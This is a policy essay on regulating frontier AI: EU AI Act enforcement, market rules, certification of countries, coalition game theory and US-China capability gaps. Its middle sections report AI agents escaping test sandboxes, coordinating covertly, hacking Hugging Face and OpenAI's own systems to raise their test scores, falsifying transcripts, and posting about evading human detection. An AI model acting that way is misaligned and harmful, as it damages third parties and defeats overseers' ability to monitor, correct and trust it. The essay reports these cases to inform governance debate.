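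The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. He is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, and he had found the Office very cooperative until then. No other arrangement described so far has required developers on three continents to answer questions.

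*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the questions covered how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

By September, public attention had moved to the AI agents that had escaped from tests. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

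A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, according to its *AI scientific panel* page.

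Regulators depend heavily on what developers choose to report. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, as Soares describes. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the later attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai.

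The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The two figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting. By either count, there is little more than one specialist for each company that received a request in August.

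The public record to early December 2026 shows no fines or recalls. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, especially since the procedural rules give it five years from a breach to impose a fine. A recall may also be less effective than it seems. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the offending model and switched to another. The regulator would then have to examine the replacement.

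Meanwhile, the EU has postponed its most important rules on how AI is used. The Act places strict duties on *high-risk* systems, including those that employers, schools and border authorities use to make decisions about people. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties on general-purpose models remain in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

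This result is awkward for people who think uses are the natural place to start regulating. Harm may be easier to define in a particular setting, but there are many settings, each needing its own standards, and inspectors must work in 27 countries. According to Yicai, only eight EU members had given the Commission a contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Rules on frontier models have been easier to put into practice because they involve a few dozen companies and one central regulator, though the hard cases are still to come.

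### One product or two

The EU has changed products worldwide before. Apple replaced the charging socket on all its new iPhones in 2023, ahead of an EU rule that required a common charger. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this influence the "Brussels effect". EU rules do not always spread this way. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which put them beyond the law's reach.

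A company facing a new rule can change its product everywhere, sell a separate version in the regulated market or leave that market. The table compares these choices using illustrative numbers. In each case, complying costs the company 2 on top of the costs in the middle columns.

| | Profit in the regulated market | Extra cost of a separate version | Extra cost of changing the product everywhere | Best choice |
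|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, rule on safety tests | 10 | 3 | 1 | Change it everywhere and keep 7 |
| Large market, ban on a feature that is popular elsewhere | 10 | 3 | 6 | Sell a separate version and keep 5 |
| Small market, rule on safety tests | 2 | 3 | 1 | Leave, because staying would lose 1 |

The EU's duties for frontier models mostly resemble the first row. If a developer tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, the results apply in every country, and it cannot protect only the European copy of the weights from theft, so doing this work for Europe alone would often make little sense. By contrast, a company can label AI-generated images or limit what a chatbot may discuss depending on where the customer is.

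Companies do sometimes withhold products. In 2024 Meta kept its open models that handle images as well as text out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. European businesses lost a tool that competitors elsewhere could use, and repeated losses like this would give voters good reason to want weaker rules.

But a company that leaves also loses customers. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The changes were modest, which helps explain why OpenAI made them. Italy's rules would probably have had less influence if they had required OpenAI to retrain the model.

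Sometimes the rule is meant to take a model off the market if its developer cannot show that it is safe enough. This protects people from a faulty medical tool or a manipulative chatbot. It does much less against cross-border threats, because a criminal in another country can still use the model to attack a German hospital.

A small country has less influence, as the last row shows. The number of users can also overstate a country's importance to a company. For example, if most ChatGPT users in India pay nothing, OpenAI might lose less revenue by leaving India than by leaving a smaller, richer market.

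Small countries can improve their position by copying a larger market's rules. If a developer has already run its tests for the EU and changed its model everywhere, a small country that accepts the same tests requires little more than paperwork. If that paperwork costs 0.5, the company keeps 1.5 of its profit there and stays. If the country designs its own tests, the case in the last row applies again. Five such countries with a common rule would together be worth 10 to the company, as much as the large market. The EU owes much of its own influence to 27 countries applying the same law.

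Copying also reduces the problem of divergent rules. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore brings its developer extra duties in Germany but does not count as a frontier model under the law in California, where many developers are based. Large developers can manage such differences, but small ones may not be able to. Perault's worry about legal costs also applies to rules on uses, since a start-up that sells a recruitment tool in 20 countries may have to satisfy 20 employment laws.

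Some differences between countries' AI rules are worth keeping. Countries disagree about privacy, free speech and the role of the police, so a single worldwide rule on these matters would impose some governments' choices on everyone else. They have less reason to disagree about whether a developer should protect its models' weights from theft, or how to test whether a model can write a computer virus.

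### The order on Claude Fable 5

A country can use market law to keep a model out, but not to make another country supply one. The American government showed in June 2026 how much this limit matters.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards to block sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. MacCarthy and Schonander report that an export-control order followed on 12 June and led the company to withdraw Fable. The order restricted only foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos, but the withdrawal cut off Americans as well, perhaps because a company that sells online access cannot quickly check every user's nationality.

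The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. As of 14 July, it still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a "debacle" and a setback for stable AI governance in America.

Fable 5 disappeared from the European market within days of its release. European regulators had no part in the decision, and there had been no finding that the model broke European law. A hospital that had started to use it would have lost access no matter how carefully it had followed the AI Act. The Commission could not have ordered Anthropic to keep offering it, because the Commission can restrict models but cannot require a company to supply them.

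The order also shows that the home government can act at the point of deployment, and with more force than the customer's government. Germany can bar an American company from the German market, but Washington can close every foreign market to it at once and punish it at home if it disobeys. Whether such restrictions make people safer depends on whether the model is more useful to attackers or to defenders abroad.

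The two kinds of law could also conflict. Suppose the United States issued a similar order while the AI Office was evaluating an American model. The EU might fine the company if it refused the examiners access, and the United States might prosecute it if it gave foreigners access. The two governments would have to negotiate an exception, so even a law that a government can pass alone may need some cooperation from others to enforce.

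### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes combining national market laws with an international body. States would agree on minimum standards for how a government oversees its AI developers. A new International AI Organization would check whether each state had suitable laws and enforced them, and certify those that did.

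Members would then pass laws against importing AI products, or other goods whose supply chains contain AI, from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those states. A state might have to adopt both restrictions to earn its own certificate, and each new member would then add to the trade that outsiders could lose.

Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and each government is responsible for applying them to its own airlines. If a foreign government's supervision falls short of these standards, American regulators can stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. This gives the airlines a strong reason to press their government for better supervision.

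The wider import ban gives countries their main incentive to comply. Suppose that a country earns 2 a year by selling AI models to members and 40 by selling them other goods made with AI, and that properly supervising its developers would cost it 5. If members banned only its models, it would do better to accept the loss of 2, but if they also banned the other goods, it would lose 42 and would probably decide to supervise its developers.

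Certification addresses several weaknesses of separate market laws. Small countries could pool their customers, and developers would face a common minimum standard instead of dozens of different ones. The international body would examine the governments that regulate companies, so it would not need the companies' secrets. More countries could also contribute than under Belfield's plan to reserve advanced chips for certified states, because every state can refuse some imports but few could stop the supply of chips.

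The main difficulty is deciding which goods to ban. A customs officer can recognise a chip but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a brake pump. Companies in many industries now use AI to write software and design products, so a ban on everything with AI in its supply chain could come close to a general embargo. Members might well impose such a ban on a small country, but they would be much less likely to impose it on the United States or China, and both countries know this. A narrower ban, covering only models and the software built on them, would be easier to enforce but would put less trade at risk.

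Bans would also hurt the members that impose them. If the organisation refused the United States a certificate, as Belfield's agency might also have to, European governments would have to cut off the American models that their banks and hospitals use. They might phase in the ban over several years or exempt essential services, though each exemption would weaken the threat.

Finally, certification reduces the independence that makes market rules attractive, because members would have to agree on the standard. A country that wanted strict tests might have to accept weaker ones to attract more members, unless the agreement let it keep stricter rules for its own market. It could still enforce its existing law during the negotiations.

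## Does the danger arise before a model is released?

The EU can order a model off its market, but not one that its developer has never released. This matters little if most of the serious danger comes from how customers use models, because the law already applies by the time they have access. But if a model can do serious harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house, a law that takes effect at sale comes too late. In that case, the government of the country where the developer works matters most.

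The question therefore separates market regulation from the other three approaches. A deal between Washington and Beijing could impose duties on nearly every frontier developer from the start of training. A limited group that included the United States could do much the same for American developers. An international body could do so for developers whose home governments agreed.

Before a model is released, thieves might copy its weights from the developer's servers, or staff might use it to build its successor and overlook faults the older model introduced. A model might also attack outsiders during a test, as happened in July 2026.

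### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In July it ran one of them through internal tests of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's flagship models, and caused most of the incident that followed.

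The test asked models to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI ran thousands of copies as separate agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and began looking for ways to cheat.

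METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had full administrative control of a research cluster.

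Nobody had told the agents to attack another company's live systems. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task but went ahead anyway, while others declined to take part. OpenAI describes the main motive as looking up solutions, whereas METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. In both accounts, the agents that attacked were trying to get a better mark.

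The unreleased setup was also much more dangerous than the product would have been. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A regulator who examined only the version on sale could have missed most of the problem.

### Who found out, and when

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand what this meant, so they repaired the affected software and the tests resumed. An alert in June had not stopped the evaluation either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It believes they would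 have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. Three days later, unusual activity on OpenAI's network set off an alarm, and on 20 July the company connected the two events. It told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, published a blog post. The EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that Brussels learned of the attack from that post. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an association of small European technology firms called Europe's response "silence". The Commission could not yet impose fines, but it could have commented.

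OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach quickly once it understood what had happened, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so keeping quiet would have been risky. OpenAI was slower to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki between May and June and made more than 18,000 posts, some about how to hide from human detection. It knew for weeks before acknowledging this in early September, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found the posts. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

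METR's investigation is the best outside check on the Hugging Face case, but it was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so the account of missed warnings in May comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about the wording. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this.

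Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of further incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones.

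### Months of internal use

Developers often use a model themselves well before they sell it. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. More recently, METR estimated that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The UN's scientific panel reported that the capacity of AI agents doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a two-month lead means the unreleased models can handle software tasks roughly 20% to 40% larger than the public ones can.

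One important internal use is research on the next model. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

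This work means that internal deployment could create risks before a model is sold. If a model with a hidden fault writes much of its successor's code and helps test it, the successor could inherit the fault before anyone outside the company has examined either model. Faster research would also leave less time to find the fault. The EU's code of practice already treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If the AI Act covers only released models, companies have to look for this ability in their products but not in the unreleased models that do most of the research.

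In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability but shared it with selected organisations. European officials wanted access too. A Commission spokesman said that, once its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It did offer the agency access to the model, Pisonero Hernández reports.

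The decision to withhold Mythos gives some support to people who want to regulate release, because the danger Anthropic had in mind would have come largely from users. But the company made that decision voluntarily. The model's weights also remained on Anthropic's servers, where thieves could try to steal them, and the selected organisations could still use the model. This limited access is hard to classify as either internal deployment or release. Anthropic would probably have placed Mythos on the EU market if one of those organisations had used it in Paris through an API, but probably not if all of them were in the United States.

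### Does the AI Act apply inside the company?

Suppose the company in California uses its model internally for four months and has some engineers in Munich. Pistillo leaves open whether the Act applies to those months and sets out the arguments on both sides.

The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines this to include supplying a system for their own use there. If the engineers in Munich use a coding tool built on the unreleased model, the company has arguably done this. The company might also be covered because its engineers are using an AI system in the EU. Even sending them the tool's research results from California might be enough, because the Act also applies when a system's output is used in the EU.

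These provisions cover AI systems, but the duties on frontier developers apply to models and begin when a model is placed on the market. Pistillo's best argument that these duties extend to internal use comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble. It treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most internal use would qualify, because a model needs surrounding software to do much useful work. It would also be odd for the Act to cover a company's weaker internal tools but not its most capable models.

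A simpler argument is that using a model in the developer's own business already counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines lend this some support by including use for "internal processes" among their examples. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market".

The opposing arguments rely mostly on exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Recital 97 itself excludes a model used only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

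Pistillo reads the exemption for science narrowly, drawing on the EU's law on chemicals, which treats scientific research as work in small quantities under controlled conditions and separates it from product development. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a frontier model that helps to train the next product would not. Pistillo recognises that the analogy has weaknesses. Some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and a discovery made with a small model may end up in a product.

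This reading is persuasive for a model that staff use every day, but much less so for the Hugging Face attack, because Article 2(8) expressly exempts testing. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting duty. The Commission would have a stronger case for any model involved that was already on sale in Europe, because the provider must assess such a model's risks throughout its life, including during development.

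In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. They also said the Commission had asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. The investigations could open in December or January, but officially the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

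Even if the Commission won, the arguments based on use in the EU would not apply to a company that kept an unreleased model, and everything the model produced, away from its European staff.

### Bringing the rules forward

Lawmakers could widen the definition of deployment, put duties on the company instead of the model, or explicitly include internal use in the law, as California has. The table compares these options for a research model being tested in California and for a finished model that staff use there.

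| Rule | What triggers it | Model under test | Model in staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, on Pistillo's reading | Use of the system or its output in the EU | Probably exempt | Covered only with a link to the EU |
| AI Act with a wider definition of deployment | Internal use, if the company has a link to the EU | Covered only if tests count as use | Covered |
| Company-based law in the home state | The company's spending on AI | Covered | Covered |
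| California's SB 53 | The company's revenue and the model's training compute | Unclear | Covered above the threshold |

A wider definition would settle most of the argument about staff use. To include the July tests, it would also have to cover running a model with tools that could affect outside systems. University laboratories do this too, so the law would need a threshold to exclude small experiments. The law would still need some connection to Europe, such as the company's sales there.

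Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the large companies that build frontier models. The law would apply to a company that spends more than some annual amount on AI research or compute. The company's duties could cover all its frontier AI work, including how it protects research secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict these duties should be.

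They argue largely that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding because it spent more time reasoning before answering. It almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Compute is also hard to count. A developer may restart a failed run halfway through, or use one model to generate training data for another, and the law would have to specify whether that computing power counts. A company's annual spending is easier to establish, and regulators would not have to reclassify the company each time it trained a new model.

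If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a company that spent $5 billion would have duties for every model it tested, including one like the July research model, whether or not it planned to release the model. But a rival that reached similar capabilities for $200 million would have none. The threshold might have to fall as frontier models became cheaper to build, and it would then cover more companies that do nothing dangerous.

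A company-based law works best in the developer's home state. The EU could adopt this approach by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to report serious incidents with its unreleased models as well. This would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers that both have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their frontier models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months. Pistillo points out that the AI Act has no equally clear statement that it covers internal use.

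SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit deception. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The Hugging Face case might therefore qualify, but OpenAI could argue that it did not show a great enough risk.

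Members of Congress responded to the incident within days. One bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require some developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, though officials would still have to learn about it in time. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting problems voluntarily. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting heavier penalties for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

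### Harms that occur in use

People who want to regulate use, like Perault, can reply that nearly all the harm AI has done so far has come from products that people were already using. This fairly describes fraud, unfair decisions about loans and jobs, sexual images of children, deepfakes, and the cases in which chatbots that flatter their users have contributed to severe mental illness. Better control of internal testing would do little for most of these victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer their proposal as a remedy for such harms.

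The Hugging Face attack did little damage compared with these harms. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and the agents took only limited private data from Hugging Face. The case for acting before release depends on what a more capable model could do in the same position. No past incident can settle that, but a count of past harms is also a poor guide, because far more people use released models and outsiders can see much more of what happens with those models. The German wiki episode might have gone uncounted if researchers had not come across it.

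Theft of a model's weights is hard to classify as a danger that arises before or after release. The weights are stolen from the developer's servers, perhaps months before release, but the harm comes later, when the thief uses the model. A law on use can punish the thief if the police can find them, but only rules that apply earlier can make the developer guard the weights properly.

OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar hacking abilities soon. A criminal could then download an open model and use it to deliberately attack a company like Hugging Face. Rules on internal testing in California would not prevent that attack.

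## How many countries have to be bound?

California can make OpenAI report on its unreleased models, but it has no such power over a company in Beijing or Paris. How much this matters depends on the danger. Everyone breathes better air if nine of ten neighbouring countries clean up their factories, but a promise by nine countries never to release a dangerous virus achieves very little if the tenth releases it.

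### Why members leave

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many states can sustain an agreement that no court or police can enforce. In his model, all states are identical and each one's restraint benefits them all, so it suits dangers that resemble air pollution.

Suppose there are ten states. A state that restrains itself gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. Acting alone, it would have a net loss of 1.5, so no state restrains itself alone. If all ten do, each receives 10 and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

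| States in the agreement | Each member gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

A state that leaves the group of ten still benefits from the other nine's restraint and avoids its own 2.5, so it gets 9. The nine could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone left, but the threat isn't credible because each would have to give up the 6.5 it still gets. The same reasoning applies to groups of nine, eight and so on, until only three states remain. If one of the three leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop. The state that left then gets nothing and would have done better to stay. No fourth state wants to join, because it already gets 3 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member.

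In general, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Repeating the game helps less than one might hope. In the earlier two-player game, the threat to race for good could deter both states from cheating, but Barrett objects that two states stuck in permanent punishment would both rather forgive and start again. He replaces that threat with a milder penalty, in which the cheat restrains itself while the others race, for as many rounds as it cheated. With the numbers here, three states would be willing to carry out this penalty, but four would do better to forgive the cheat at once.

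Barrett's most discouraging result is that fewer states stay in an agreement when cooperation is more valuable. If each state's restraint were worth 2 to everyone instead of 1, all ten states would gain 17.5 each by restraining themselves, but only two would stay in the agreement. If it were worth 0.26, all ten would stay, but each would gain only 0.1.

Real treaties often have more than three members. The average environmental agreement has 25, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Karp and Simon (2012) also point out, in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, that the consensus about small groups rests on examples with particular formulas. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Barrett discusses. Its members restrict trade with outsiders, and the richer countries would have wanted to ban the chemicals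 anyway. So three isn't a forecast for AI. But once a pact is large enough to survive a departure, a member can do better by leaving, unless the others can withhold something from it.

### Two large states, or one careless developer

Unlike Barrett's states, the states that matter for AI are not identical. Suppose two of the ten host most of the frontier developers, and their restraint produces 80% of the benefit. Restraint by each of these two then gives every state a benefit of 4, and restraint by each of the other eight gives every state 0.25, so the total benefit to each state is still 10. The two large states have more to give up, so suppose each loses 5 by exercising restraint.

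A large state acting alone would lose 1. If both large states act, each receives 8 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 3. Neither has a reason to leave, because the other would then stop and both would get nothing. The eight small states receive 8 without acting. Signing them all up would add only 2 for each state and might take years. On these numbers, a deal between the two large states looks sufficient, and their combined 80% share is close to the real American and Chinese share of AI compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 82%.

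The result changes if every state gets 10 when all developers everywhere show restraint, and nothing if even one does not. The two large states still give up 5 each, but a single company in a third country can reduce their benefit to zero, however large their share of the world's chips.

Free-riding also disappears in this case, since a state that deserts would destroy its own benefit along with everyone else's. The problem is whether each government can control its developers. Suppose the two large states are certain to succeed and each of the other eight has a 95% chance. All eight then succeed with a probability of about 66%, and the deal is worth 6.6 minus 5, or 1.6, to each large state. If the smaller governments supervise their companies somewhat less well and each one's chance falls to 90%, the probability that all eight succeed drops to 43%, and each large state loses 0.7 by restraining.

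### Which case each danger resembles

Addressing consumer harm requires binding the fewest countries, and one government or one market is usually enough. If a chatbot feeds a Spanish teenager's delusions, European law can deal with the company that offers it in Spain, whatever Brazil decides. But one government or market is not enough when the service is hidden abroad, as a website that makes fake sexual images may be.

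In a military rivalry, the rivals are the countries that need to be bound. Much of what the United States and China fear from military AI is how the other might use it, so the two can remove a good deal of that danger between themselves. A deal between them doesn't remove the danger from other countries, though. Their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons leaves out Russia, whose arsenal is far larger than China's, and six other nuclear-armed states.

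Loss of control is harder to classify. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face add up, as in Barrett's model, so fewer careless tests mean fewer incidents, and most of the companies that run such tests are in two countries. But a model that could seize critical systems and resist shutdown would endanger everyone, wherever its developer was. Because of this danger, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a halt to frontier development, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the halt must extend to all countries. Only a developer near the frontier could build such a model, so the number of countries that matter is small today and rises as others catch up.

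Misuse by criminals comes closest to the all-or-nothing case, because a criminal can choose the least protected model in the world. If nine capable models refuse to help with an attack on a hospital, the criminal uses the tenth, so binding nine developers out of ten gives far less than 90% of the protection. It still helps if the tenth model is weaker, or if it arrives months later and the hospital has used that time to repair its systems.

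### How far behind the others are

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

More recent figures suggest a smaller gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open model on a given day with the first closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison includes only models that the public can use. If METR is right that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the best public ones, Kimi was about five months behind the frontier, although Moonshot presumably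 has unreleased models too.

The measured gap between models depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private. Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on new problems. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a lag of several months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But on Epoch AI's index, a gap of 8 points, or about 5% of a leading model's score, corresponds to four months.

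Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up in "a couple of years". These are rough estimates, and they add that nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence. A two-year delay would be useful but modest if superintelligence is ten years away, but would triple the time available for safety work if it is one year away.

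The longer delay depends on other countries having little compute. Epoch AI estimates that everyone outside the United States and China has about 18% of total compute. That is nearly twice China's share, but spread over many countries.

A determined government could move faster by concentrating its effort. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a pact between China and the NATO countries, and an outsider that was well behind until it acquired enough chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre should take 12. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice, so they can stay ahead of an outsider that has started to build. On this view, the two years could shrink to less than one if somebody sold the outsider the chips.

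### Followers who copy

These lags also depend on how the followers keep up. One method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

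The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether it is improper to use US models to train Chinese ones. Chinese officials reportedly defended the practice in talks in July as a standard technique. Informed people also disagree about how much it explains the narrowing gap between the two countries' models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

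Their disagreement bears on what a pause would achieve. Suppose American companies stop and Chinese companies draw level seven months later, leaving them no stronger American model to copy. If copying had supplied half of their speed, further progress would take them twice as long. If it had supplied very little, they would pass the Americans at nearly full speed. So the American official's view, which people in Washington tend to cite as a reason for toughness towards China, also makes a unilateral pause look less dangerous.

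Beijing's intentions also matter. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to strengthen the whole economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, a Chinese company that caught up might have less official encouragement to keep racing. But companies have their own aims, and a government can change its mind once it is ahead.

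American developers can try to stop distillation by closing suspicious accounts, which requires no treaty. They can't stop it completely while they sell access worldwide, because a customer in a third country can pass on the model's answers.

### The same ability from fewer chips

A limit that binds two countries also weakens over time, because developers keep finding better methods and data, which let a later model match an earlier one with less training compute.

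Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has a capability score of 126. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter as much, and scores 141. If the two had scored the same, the compute needed would have fallen about 1.8-fold a year. Because the newer model scores much higher, the true rate over that period was probably faster. Another pair suggests a much faster fall. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model released ten months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the compute.

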